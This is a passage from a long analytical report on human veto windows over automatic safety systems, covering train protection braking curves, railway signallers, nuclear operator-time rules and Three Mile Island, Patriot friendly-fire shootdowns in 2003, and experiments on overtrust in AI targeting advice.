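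Saoulidis attributes the margin to comfort and caution. The permitted speed is close to the speed that triggers the warning, so a driver who follows it exactly is always about to set off an alarm. Passengers also prefer gentle braking, at 0.5 to 0.6 m/s² according to the thesis. In the 2,107-metre example, a driver who waited the full 9 seconds after the indication would have to brake at an average of almost 0.6 m/s² to stop in the remaining distance, while one who started within about 3 seconds could brake at 0.5 m/s². A driver who wants to brake comfortably therefore has much less time to respond than the system allows.

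Drivers' own margins also reduce capacity. Planners who assume that trains follow the permitted speed exactly will expect more trains than the line can carry. Cutting the official allowance might not recover the lost capacity, because drivers could increase their own margins in response.

Saoulidis designed a gentler braking curve that starts earlier to allow extra time, and simulated it between Amsterdam and Utrecht, the busiest line in the Netherlands. In the simulation, it fitted the existing timetable and used less energy than drivers' current braking. But the comparison was with drivers who already brake early, and it covered only one route and two types of passenger train.

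The thesis cites a description by ProRail, the Dutch rail infrastructure manager, of an "offensive" style in which drivers who want to make up time drive right at the permitted speed and accept warnings as part of the job. These drivers no longer take the sound as a sign that something has gone wrong. If one of them later misses an indication through inattention, the warning may not seem urgent, even though it leaves only 2 seconds to react.

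*ETCS Braking curves*, a web page from the Czech signalling manufacturer AŽD, makes the plainest complaint that the curves are too cautious. It says the system can brake a train that is already slowing enough to stop 30 metres short of its target. This happens because the calculation assumes the train will hold its present speed until the automatic brakes take effect, even if the driver is already braking.

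An example with partly invented numbers shows how this happens. A freight train is slowing steadily at 0.3 m/s² and will stop 30 metres early. Its emergency brakes take 12.8 seconds to build up, as in one of the Agency's freight examples, and are then assumed to slow it at 0.5 m/s². At speed v, the train has v²/0.6 + 30 metres left. The computer calculates that it needs

12.8v + v²/1.0 metres.

At 100 km/h the train has plenty of room. Once it has slowed to about 59 km/h, it has only the 482 metres that the calculation requires, so the emergency brake comes on. This is a nuisance activation, because the driver has done nothing wrong.

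AŽD wants the calculation to account for how fast the train is already slowing, and says the latest ETCS specification is still too restrictive. In the meantime, trains that must stop very close to the end of their permitted route may rely on a release speed, a low speed at which the supervision is looser, or on an override. Both put more responsibility on the driver, so braking too early can weaken the protection, just as early pull-ups might have led fighter pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. However, AŽD is promoting its own remedy, and supports it with calculations and simulations, which don't show how often drivers experience such braking or how they respond.

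### Pressing a control to stay in charge

ETCS brakes only when the train gets close to a limit. If a driver passes out on a clear line, the train can run on for many kilometres before that happens, so many trains also have a vigilance device, which brakes the train unless the driver presses a control at intervals. Like some medical devices, it treats a lack of response as a sign of incapacity.

The longer the interval between required presses, the farther a train can travel with nobody in charge. Suppose a device requires a press every 30 seconds and, if none comes, sounds an alarm for 5 seconds before braking. If the driver loses consciousness just after a press, the train will run for 35 seconds before the brakes apply, covering about 1.6 km at 160 km/h. With a 60-second interval, it will run for 65 seconds and cover about 2.9 km.

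A shorter interval also means more presses. Over eight hours at the controls, the 30-second device requires 960 and the 60-second device 480. An action repeated the same way hundreds of times a day can easily become an unthinking habit. The driver may then keep pressing while daydreaming or looking at a phone, and the device will not detect the inattention. Shortening the interval would detect an unconscious driver sooner but probably strengthen the habit.

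This argument is based on how the device works and on the similar habit of drone operators who approved a computer's proposals automatically. Train recorders would provide better evidence. If they showed that drivers who passed a red signal had pressed the control on time right up to that moment, the presses would clearly not have been a sign that the drivers were paying attention to the line.

Changing the timing of the requests would not solve the problem, because a driver can learn to respond to a light or sound at any moment without looking outside. Counting ordinary driving actions, such as adjusting the power or brakes, as presses of the control would help more. The driver would then get fewer requests, and more of the responses would be part of driving. On a long stretch at constant speed, though, the driver may have nothing to adjust and would still have to press the control.

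Continuous train protection makes habitual pressing less dangerous. If a driver presses the control without watching the line and misses an indication, ETCS will still warn the driver and then brake. Some older systems react only when a train passes a red signal, which the European Railway Agency compares to a parachute opening too close to the ground. A driver's inattention matters far more on lines with these systems, and a vigilance device that accepts habitual presses may not detect it.

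### Signallers who leave the automation alone

Railway control rooms offer rare evidence on how experienced people monitor an automatic system in real work. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) reports observations of British signallers who use Automatic Route Setting, a system that does most of their work. It sets each train's route from the timetable and decides which late train should go first. Signallers can overrule it by setting a different route before it acts or by switching it off for one section of track.

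The system does not announce which route it is about to set, so signallers' time to intervene starts when they foresee a bad decision. A signaller who knows the system well may foresee one minutes ahead, while a less knowledgeable colleague has a few seconds or finds out afterwards. Understanding the system therefore gives signallers more time without delaying the automation.

Balfe and colleagues observed 21 signallers in 24 sessions of 90 minutes at four control centres, noting every 5 seconds what each was doing. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. This last share, which the researchers call quiet time, ranged from 4% to 66%. Signallers spent most of the remaining time planning and communicating.

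The signallers also rated 19 statements about the system. Those with a lot of quiet time were more likely than those with little to agree that the system's actions were easy to understand. When unsure about one of its decisions, they were also more confident that the system was right. Signallers who rarely intervened reported more trust in the system and a better understanding of how it worked and why it made its decisions.

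The evidence for a link between understanding and quiet time is weak. The comparison had only seven signallers in each group, and only two of the 19 statements showed a difference, when chance alone would produce about one. The result for ease of understanding is also almost exactly at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence for a link with intervention is stronger, because seven statements showed a difference. Signallers who monitored a lot and those who monitored little did not differ on any statement, so the study does not show that trust reduces monitoring in general.

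The study by Balfe and colleagues also does not show that signallers were complacent when they left the system alone. Most sessions ran smoothly, and the researchers did not test whether signallers missed any wrong decisions. People who understand a system may know when it needs watching. The signallers all agreed that this system worked well in normal running, but they strongly doubted that it coped with disruption.

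The signallers' breaks were also short. A quiet spell at the desk lasted 20 seconds on average and a spell away from it about a minute, and nobody stayed away for as long as 3 minutes. Even so, a silent 10-second veto message could have appeared and expired during an average break. A sound might have alerted a signaller at the desk, but one who was away would have needed either a much longer window or an alarm loud enough to hear from there.

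## Nuclear reactors: automatic shutdown and the thirty-minute rule

Nuclear power plants shut down their reactors automatically within seconds of a serious fault, without giving the operators a chance to object. Cooling the reactor afterwards takes much longer, and regulators in several countries expect the automatic systems to keep the plant safe without the operators' help for about the first 30 minutes. Train protection works in the opposite order, giving the driver about 13 seconds to brake before the computer does.

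Operators get this half hour to think rather than to cancel anything, so the nuclear rules are only indirect evidence about veto windows. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident is more relevant because operators there cut back an automatic safety system that was working correctly.

### Seconds to stop the reactor, hours to cool it

The accident at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania, began when the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so its cooling water grew hotter and the pressure rose. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core automatically and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive decay still produced about 6% as much heat as the reactor had before the shutdown.

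A 10-second veto window would have more than doubled the time to shutdown. In those 10 seconds, the reactor would have produced as much heat as nearly 3 minutes of decay at 6% of full power. The owner mainly loses some electricity in an unnecessary shutdown, so a veto could prevent only a small loss but might do great harm.

Operators may have more time for later actions, such as starting a backup cooling system. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically if a fault needs a response within about 30 minutes. For slower faults, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lets designers rely on operators to start a system by hand, provided there is enough time and a written procedure. Designers must also assess how an operator could make matters worse.

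### Where the thirty minutes comes from

Western European regulators apply the same 30-minute rule to existing reactors and require a justification for any design that needs operators to act sooner. The IAEA gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

The European rule counts the thirty minutes from the fault itself, whereas ONR counts them from when the operators can see that a safety system is needed. If an alarm comes 4 minutes after the fault, the European rule leaves operators only 26 minutes to respond.

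The thirty-minute figure is based on the idea that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an emergency begins, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand what has happened. ONR acknowledges that it does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would vary with the fault and the plant. Designers also use the rule to size equipment. For example, if an automatic system uses 2 tonnes of cooling water a minute, its tank must hold at least 60 tonnes.

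The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered whether to automate more of the operators' work. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, its 1982 assessment assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 actions in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000 demands. On these figures, automation makes failure 100 times less likely for an early action but only 10 times less likely for a later one.

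This supports leaving later actions to people, but the figures were assumptions, and the NRC called the uncertainties in its analysis very large. It estimated that the changes would cost $72 million and prevent about four core meltdowns in every 10 million years of reactor operation. It imposed no new requirement, because plants had meanwhile improved their training, simulators and emergency procedures.

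The 30-minute rule covers only the first response to an unexpected event. The 30 minutes do not restart when new information arrives, though the plant's owner must still show that operators have enough time for later tasks. For an action outside the control room, ONR wants designers to allow 30 minutes for diagnosis, plus the time to pass on the instruction, travel and do the work. If those took 3, 10 and 5 minutes, designers could not assume the action was complete until 48 minutes after the alarm.

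### Adding up the time to notice, diagnose and act

A single figure applies equally to common minor faults and rare major ones. The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), instead has designers add an interval for diagnosis to one for the operator's action. The total is the earliest time at which designers may count on the action in their analysis, and it depends partly on how often that type of event is expected.

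The standard began as a way to decide early in a design whether a person could do a job or it had to be automated. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper on the 1984 edition, describes that edition's timing requirements as simple and deliberately cautious. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers validating and tracking response times.

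The NRC uses a similar sum when a plant wants to rely on operators, for example as a backup in case faulty software disables the automatic protection. In its review plan for human factors, the NRC (2016) compares the time available with the time required. An action is acceptable only if

time available > time required + margin.

An example with invented times shows how this test differs from the 30-minute rule. A cooling pump fails, an alarm sounds a minute later, and the operators must start a backup by hand. Analysts expect them to take 12 minutes to notice and diagnose the fault and 5 minutes to start the backup. The backup must be running by minute 25 to prevent damage.

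| Step | Minutes after the fault, as estimated | Minutes after the fault, under ONR's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 1 | 1 |
| Operators begin to act | 13 | 31 |
| Backup is running | 18 | 36 |
| Response deadline | 25 | 25 |

The design fails ONR's rule by 11 minutes. The designer would normally have to automate the action or change the plant so that the deadline came later. The owner of an existing plant could still argue for relying on the operators, but would have to show why automation was not reasonably practicable.

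Under the NRC's test, the time available is 24 minutes from the alarm and the time required is 17. Adding a 5-minute margin to the time required gives 22 minutes, which is less than 24, so the design passes based on these estimates. Because the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes, the NRC would expect the designer to check the estimate by at least two methods. The plant's operating crews must then perform the task in real time on a simulator of their own control room.

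Suppose five crews take 13, 15, 16, 17 and 20 minutes. Their average is 16.2 minutes, which meets the first requirement because it is no longer than the estimated 17 minutes. But each crew must also finish within the time available after the margin is added. The slowest crew's 20 minutes plus the 5-minute margin is 25 minutes, one more than the 24 available, so the design fails. The NRC then expects the designer to change the design, and to consider automation if no manual method works.

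Testing every crew helps reveal a slow one that an average would hide, but it is much weaker evidence that operators will almost never fail. If five crews each succeed once, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 45%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. Recorded times are more informative than a count of passes, because a crew that finishes 10 minutes early is more reassuring than one that finishes with seconds to spare. But simulator crews, like the volunteers in driving studies, expect an emergency.

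### Alarms in simpler plants

Thirty minutes would be far too long for some jobs. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already paying attention to the load and can respond to any of a few obvious faults by stopping the crane. It accepts that a shorter time may be reasonable if the signal is clear, the action is simple, and the operator has little to decide and everything they need within reach. In a nuclear chemical plant, the response may be to make the equipment safe and leave the building, which can also take less than 30 minutes. ONR does not set a shorter standard time for these plants, so the owner has to justify any shorter time.

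In any process plant where an operator's response to an alarm counts as protection, the alarm setting determines how much time the operator has. The NRC describes a reactor where operators were to begin switching from an emergency water tank to another supply when the tank's low-level alarm went off. The switch required more than 10 manual steps, and the designers had set the alarm level to leave time for them.

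An alarm set at a fixed tank level gives operators less time when the break in a pipe is larger, because the tank drains faster. If the alarm sounds with 150,000 gallons left, operators have 15 minutes when the pumps draw 10,000 gallons a minute and 75 minutes when they draw 2,000. The same problem led fighter engineers to abandon a fixed height for the automatic pull-up and calculate the remaining time instead. A process designer who keeps a fixed level has to set it for the fastest leak, so the alarm will seem early in every slower one.

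### Three Mile Island and the operators who stopped the cooling

After the reactor at Three Mile Island shut down, a relief valve that had opened to reduce the pressure stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. Within about 2½ minutes, the operators had stopped one pump and cut back the flow from the other.

| Time after the first pump stopped | Event |
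|---|---|
| 8 s | The reactor shuts down automatically |
| 13 s | The relief valve should close but sticks open |
| 2 min | Two emergency pumps start, adding about 1,000 gallons a minute |
| 4½ min | Operators stop one pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| 5½ min | The reactor's cooling water starts to boil |
| 10½ min | Operators stop the second pump, then restart a pump about a minute later |
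| 2 h 22 min | Operators close a backup valve, which ends the leak |

The preliminary chronology in the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) gives the times for stopping the second pump and restarting one. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of water, an average of 320 gallons a minute. The emergency pumps could have supplied about three times as much. If the operators had left them running, the stuck valve would have been a minor inconvenience for the plant's owner. Instead, as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water before 7 a.m., less than three hours after the accident began.

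The operators cut the flow because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system. They took this to mean that the whole system had plenty of water. They had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, which would make the pressure harder to control. In fact, steam bubbles were forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the tank. The operators should have recognised from the falling pressure that there was a leak, but more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

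The operators checked what the machine was doing and decided that it was wrong, so this was not automation bias. Earlier needless activations may have made that easier to believe. The NRC described reviews of records from 1969 to 1980 which found that emergency injection often started when it wasn't needed, particularly in reactors from Westinghouse and from Babcock & Wilcox, which built the one at Three Mile Island. Operators at Babcock & Wilcox plants contributed to the high rate by routinely starting the pumps by hand after a shutdown. However, the operator who cut the flow said he did so because the water level was rising, so the influence of earlier activations is a guess.

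A longer window would probably not have helped. The crew misunderstood the leak for more than two hours, over four times the rule's 30 minutes. A light on the control panel showed that the power holding the relief valve open had gone off, and they assumed that the valve had closed. As in the drone experiment, having more time helped little without the right information. ONR also warns its inspectors that time may not be the main influence on how well operators perform.

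Accounts differ on why someone finally closed the backup valve. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it, but also that the crew could think of nothing else to try. If the supervisor did suggest it, they may have seen the problem more easily because they had not spent two hours with the wrong explanation.

### Who may stop a safety system

A week after the accident, the NRC told plants with reactors of the same make that operators must not override automatic safety systems. Once the emergency pumps had started because of low pressure, operators had to leave them on until one of two conditions held:

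- Both pumps of a separate low-pressure system were each delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute, and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes.
- The emergency pumps had run for 20 minutes, and the reactor's cooling water was at least 50°F below its boiling point.

The temperature condition matters more than the 20 minutes. At Three Mile Island, the pumps started after 2 minutes, so a rule based on time alone would have let the operators stop them at minute 22. The crew still thought the system was too full at that point, so waiting would only have delayed the mistake. The temperature condition would have kept the pumps on because the water was at its boiling point.

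On 21 April, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) added an exception that let operators turn off a safety system when leaving it on would be unsafe, for example because it could damage the reactor vessel. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-08* applied the same rule to plants with boiling-water reactors.

Another NRC instruction from the period was looser, and prohibited operators from overriding a safety system "without careful review of plant conditions". That wording relied on the operators' judgement, so it might not have stopped the crew at Three Mile Island, who had looked at the water level and thought they understood it.

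ONR now expects the equipment itself to prevent this kind of mistake. During the first 30 minutes, operators should be unable to turn off or reduce a safety system that is working properly while the signal that started it persists. They can still start a system before the automatic controls do, or step in if one fails. This lets operators correct a machine that does too little, while preventing the wrongful vetoes that made waiting so harmful in the earlier worked example.

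The arrangement works only if the signal is right. If a faulty sensor keeps triggering a safety system that isn't needed, operators who can't turn the system off have to put up with the consequences. This is usually acceptable for a reactor shutdown but less so for a water injection that might damage the vessel.

### When the automation fails instead

At Three Mile Island, the operators were wrong to override the automatic injection. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues tested how well people cope when the automation or the equipment fails, in an experiment at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre (*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, 2015). Sixteen laboratory employees ran a simulated chemical plant that supplied two customers with a mixture of hot water and a fictional chemical. They had to keep seven tank levels, temperatures and concentrations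 within set ranges.

Each person used four levels of automation:

- With manual control, they operated every pump and valve themselves.
- With intermediate control, the computer suggested a fix when a reading started to drift, and carried it out if they approved. It also estimated how long they had before the problem occurred.
- With adaptable control, they could hand over parts of the process to the computer and take them back.
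- With automatic control, the computer ran everything unless they switched a pump or valve to manual.

After a day of training, participants came back for four sessions. In each session they spent 20 minutes at each level, during which a customer's order changed twice and a pump developed a fault twice. Le Blanc and colleagues measured how long any reading was out of range, counting the minute before and the minute after each event.

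| Level | Seconds out of range in the minute before an order changed | In the minute after production resumed | In the minute after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

Automation kept the plant steadier in normal running but left people slower to recover from a fault. Compared with manual control, automatic control reduced the time out of range by 5.7 seconds in an ordinary minute but increased it by 10.9 seconds in the minute after a fault. By this measure, automatic control is better unless new faults occur in more than about a third of all minutes. But the measure weights every second equally, and a few seconds out of range during a fault could be far more dangerous than the same time in normal running.

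The results may also overstate how well manual control works. The simulator introduced a fault only when all seven readings were in range, so people working manually never had to handle a new fault while they were already struggling, which is when they might cope worst in a real plant.

After faults, the plant also shut itself down for safety about twice as often under automatic control as under manual control. This comparison is less convincing because one participant had 23 shutdowns in 29 trials, roughly half of all shutdowns after faults.

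Le Blanc and colleagues conclude that automation also made people less aware of the plant's condition, but the differences were tiny. On questions about recent events, participants averaged 5.81 out of 6 with manual control and 5.73 with automatic control. On questions about which readings were out of range, they did slightly worse with manual control. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each trial, but the published results do not include their answers.

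An earlier version of the experiment with 101 students found no difference between intermediate and adaptable control. In the later one, adaptable control was better in normal operation but worse after a fault. None of the levels gave people a veto with a deadline. The intermediate level came closest because it showed an estimate of the time remaining, but the computer did nothing if the person did not approve its suggestion.

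The participants also kept improving after their training. In the minute after a fault, readings were out of range for an average of 15.1 seconds on the first day of testing and 8.1 seconds on the fourth. A designer who measured response times on the fourth day would therefore underestimate how long people take when they are out of practice. Reactor operators may go years without facing a particular emergency outside a simulator, so the NRC expects plants to keep monitoring whether operators can still perform the actions the safety analysis relies on.

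## Air defence systems that fire unless an operator stops them

An air defence system that fires at the wrong target can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, whereas an unnecessary reactor shutdown mainly means the plant's owner loses some electricity. Holding fire is dangerous too, because a real missile may arrive within a minute or two. The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptor missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The official inquiries describe what the crews knew and, in one case, how long they had to decide. In that case the crew launched the missile themselves, so the inquiries are only indirect evidence about vetoes.

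### Approving a launch or stopping one

An air defence system can require an operator to approve each launch, which is called management by consent, or it can fire unless an operator stops it, which is called management by exception. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* (Faris, 2026) uses the common military terms for these, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop".

Whether a system needs approval to fire or fires unless stopped matters most in a large attack. Suppose a system detects what appear to be 12 missiles and has 40 seconds to fire at them, and an operator needs 5 seconds to check each one. The operator can check only eight, so if every launch needs approval, any missiles among the other four get through. If the system fires unless stopped, it engages all 12, but four are unchecked and any of those could be a friendly aircraft. With a single target and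 40 seconds, the operator has time to check it under either arrangement.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But in 30 days of fighting, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

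### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The battery's crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

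The British inquiry found several reasons why the crew did not recognise the mistake:

- The computer's criteria covered many types of anti-radiation missile from around the world, so they were very broad. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal. Its equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
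- The battery could check an encrypted identification code but did not have the unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used. These might not have helped if the power failure had silenced both.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
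- Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats. It had not concentrated on threats specific to Iraq or on false alarms.

The Patriot crew had a minute, much longer than a fighter pilot or a driver gets, but they had little information to check the classification against. The drone operators in the MIT experiment had a similar problem when the order to spare a target arrived late in the countdown. The Patriot crew broke no rule by firing, because the rules of engagement allowed them to defend themselves against an anti-radiation missile.

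Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado without better judgement from anyone, because the radar would have collected the missing evidence. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A delay before an automatic launch can therefore prevent mistakes even if nobody uses the veto, provided that the system cancels the launch when the classification changes.

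The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and engage early. An early launch leaves time for another if the first interceptor misses. If each interceptor hits 80% of the time, two independent attempts raise the chance of a hit to 96%. A crew that waits until there is time for only one launch could get much of this benefit by firing two interceptors together, although both might miss for the same reason. This would also use an extra interceptor whenever one would have been enough.

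### Two batteries that made the same mistake

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official findings. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and judged that the supposed missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators more confident that the others were right.

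Agreement between batteries is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose a battery's computer wrongly classifies 1 in 100 aircraft on a particular type of flight path. Two batteries with independent errors would both be wrong about 1 in 10,000. If they use the same software and track the aircraft on the same path, the second may misclassify nearly every aircraft that the first does, and both would then be wrong about almost 1 in 100. In that case, waiting for the second battery's report takes time and adds little information.

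The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation as finding that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", and that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status. The quoted wording does not specify whether a person then fired the missiles or the system fired them once it was ready. If the system fired by itself, the order to get ready was effectively the decision to launch, and anyone expecting another approval step could have missed the chance to stop the launch.

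### How a rare error became 18% of launches

Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so the error rate was about 1 in 20,000 flights. The two errors were a large share of engagements because enemy missiles were much rarer than friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly aircraft flights to each enemy missile.

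With so many friendly flights, an aircraft's failure to identify itself is weak evidence that it is hostile. Suppose 5% of friendly aircraft don't answer the identification signal. Then 200 friendly flights would fail to answer for each enemy missile. If the computer mistook just one of those 200 for a missile, half of what it classified as missiles would be friendly aircraft. The 5% is invented, but the Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises.

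In the earlier worked example, a veto window was worthwhile only if more than about 26% of alarms were false. The threshold was that high because a false action did just 20 units of harm, a fifth as much as a wrongly cancelled rescue. If 18% of alarms are false and people make no wrong vetoes, a window becomes worthwhile once a false action does more than about 31 units of harm. Most people would probably put the harm of killing a friendly crew well above that.

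The 18% counts only launches, though. Including any cases in which Patriot crews correctly held fire against other friendly aircraft would raise the share of false alarms. The inquiries into the shootdowns don't show how often operators prevented a mistake, so they can't show how well human supervision worked overall.

### Hawley's account of trust and training

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns after the general in charge of air defence training at Fort Bliss asked how the Army had got into a position where they were almost inevitable. The general was worried about operators' lack of vigilance and their "absolute trust in automation". In 2004, Hawley's team read documents from the inquiries, interviewed people who knew the system, and watched Patriot crews train and operate.

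Hawley traces the problem to decisions made years earlier. As the Army added automation over 25 years, crews gradually went from controlling Patriot by hand to supervising a largely automatic system. Designers paid little attention to which tasks this left for people or whether people could do them. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but crews' training and procedures did not cover this, so crews could intervene but did not know when they were most likely to need to.

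Training also rewarded speed and routine. Hawley quotes the Army inquiry's criticism of "rote drills" and reports that the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track all the aircraft around them had weakened.

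Hawley concludes that these conditions led to automation bias. This is plausible, but the evidence can't show whether the crews fired because of bias or because they lacked information. A sceptical crew might also have fired at the Tornado, because the identification check seemed to confirm the computer's mistake. Hawley's team did not measure how much the crews had trusted the system, or compare them with crews who had correctly held fire. The failure to pass on the test results is a better-supported explanation, and it suggests a remedy that doesn't require a longer wait. A crew who knew that a descending aircraft could look like an anti-radiation missile would at least have known to watch for a change in its path.

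Hawley recommended that soldiers, not the automated system, make the final decision to fire, and that the Army train them to a higher standard. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control. These changes would reduce the risk to friendly aircraft, but requiring an operator to approve every launch could let missiles through in a heavy attack. In Iraq, none of the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged caused damage. An army could require approval when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber missiles, and let the system fire unless an operator stops it during a large attack. Someone would have to recognise the change in time, and if the switch back to approval came too late, the system could fire automatically into airspace full of friendly aircraft.

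### People who changed their minds when a robot disagreed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024) reports two experiments at the University of California, Merced, that tested how readily people give up their own judgement in a simulated drone strike. The experiments had 135 and 423 participants, according to the Houston Herald. Participants saw eight photographs for less than a second each, every one marked with a symbol for an ally or an enemy. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it showed an ally or an enemy and choose whether to fire a missile.

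A robot then agreed or disagreed with the choice, and the participant had two chances to change it. The researchers had warned participants that the robot could be wrong, but its advice was actually random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, according to UC Merced's *Study* (2024). Accuracy fell from about 70% for their first choices to about 50% for their final choices.

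The robot's advice made people's decisions worse, but these figures don't quite fit together if it disagreed with them half the time. Someone who is right 70% of the time and reverses two-thirds of the disputed choices, regardless of which are right, would end up right about 57% of the time. For accuracy to fall to 50%, the robot would have to disagree in about three-quarters of cases, or people would have to give up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

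Taking advice can still be reasonable when one's own memory is poor. If both answers are equally likely and the person and the adviser make mistakes independently, a person who is right 70% of the time should switch to the adviser's answer only if the adviser is right more than 70% of the time. The participants never learned whether they had been right, so they could not compare their accuracy with the robot's. They also became significantly more confident when the robot agreed with them, much as the Patriot operators near Karbala did when other operators repeated their mistake.

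The experiments don't show how long a veto window should be, because the time pressure came from showing the photographs only briefly, not from a countdown to the final decision. The participants made their own choice before hearing from the robot, whereas an operator with a veto usually sees the machine's choice first, which might make the operator even more likely to accept it. But an operator can often look at the evidence again, which the participants could not. Requiring operators to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's would reveal disagreements, but it would use up part of the window.

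### Four seconds compared with fifteen

Other experiments have varied the decision time directly, though without a veto. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 Belgian military cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike. In some trials, an AI system advised them. Participants rated how responsible they felt for each decision from −100 to 100.

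Participants' average rating of their feeling of responsibility was 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4 seconds. The shorter time may weaken that feeling slightly, but a difference of 2.5 points on a 200-point scale is too small to support much of a conclusion about real operators. AI advice had a larger effect, reducing the average from 75.2 to 69.1. Salatino and colleagues had expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI and change their decisions, but they report no effect of time on how often participants attacked.

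Salatino and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft that is more relevant to mistakes. People accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission, and they detected fewer of the automation's errors with 12 seconds than with 25. This is direct evidence that extra time can help people catch a machine's mistakes when they have something to check its advice against. But the participants were rejecting advice, whereas an air defence operator has to stop a launch that will otherwise go ahead.

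### Should the law set a minimum of five seconds?

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, sets no minimum decision time. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and the revised version was still current in 2026. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible standard that varies with the weapon and the situation. People can exercise the required judgement by deciding when, where and how to use a weapon, without approving each shot.

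The directive requires autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If a weapon can't do so, it must stop or seek further input from an operator. This limits how long the weapon can act without an operator, but it doesn't guarantee the operator enough time to think.

In ARI's policy proposal *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik calls for at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. She argues that drivers taking over from an automated car can't understand the situation in less than about three seconds, and that their understanding improves until about seven seconds. For an upper limit, she cites research in which soldiers were worse at telling friends from enemies when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds.

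The evidence for a five-second minimum is weak. An operator with a veto may need less time than a driver, because cancelling is easier than driving, or more, because the evidence about a distant target is harder to interpret. The upper limit is based on delays in updating positions, which deprive a soldier of information. A pause before firing can instead let new information arrive, as it probably would have done for the Tornado. ARI says that the Patriot operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The British inquiry's figure of about one minute to decide is more credible, because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. The Patriot crew therefore fired even though it had about 12 times the proposed minimum.

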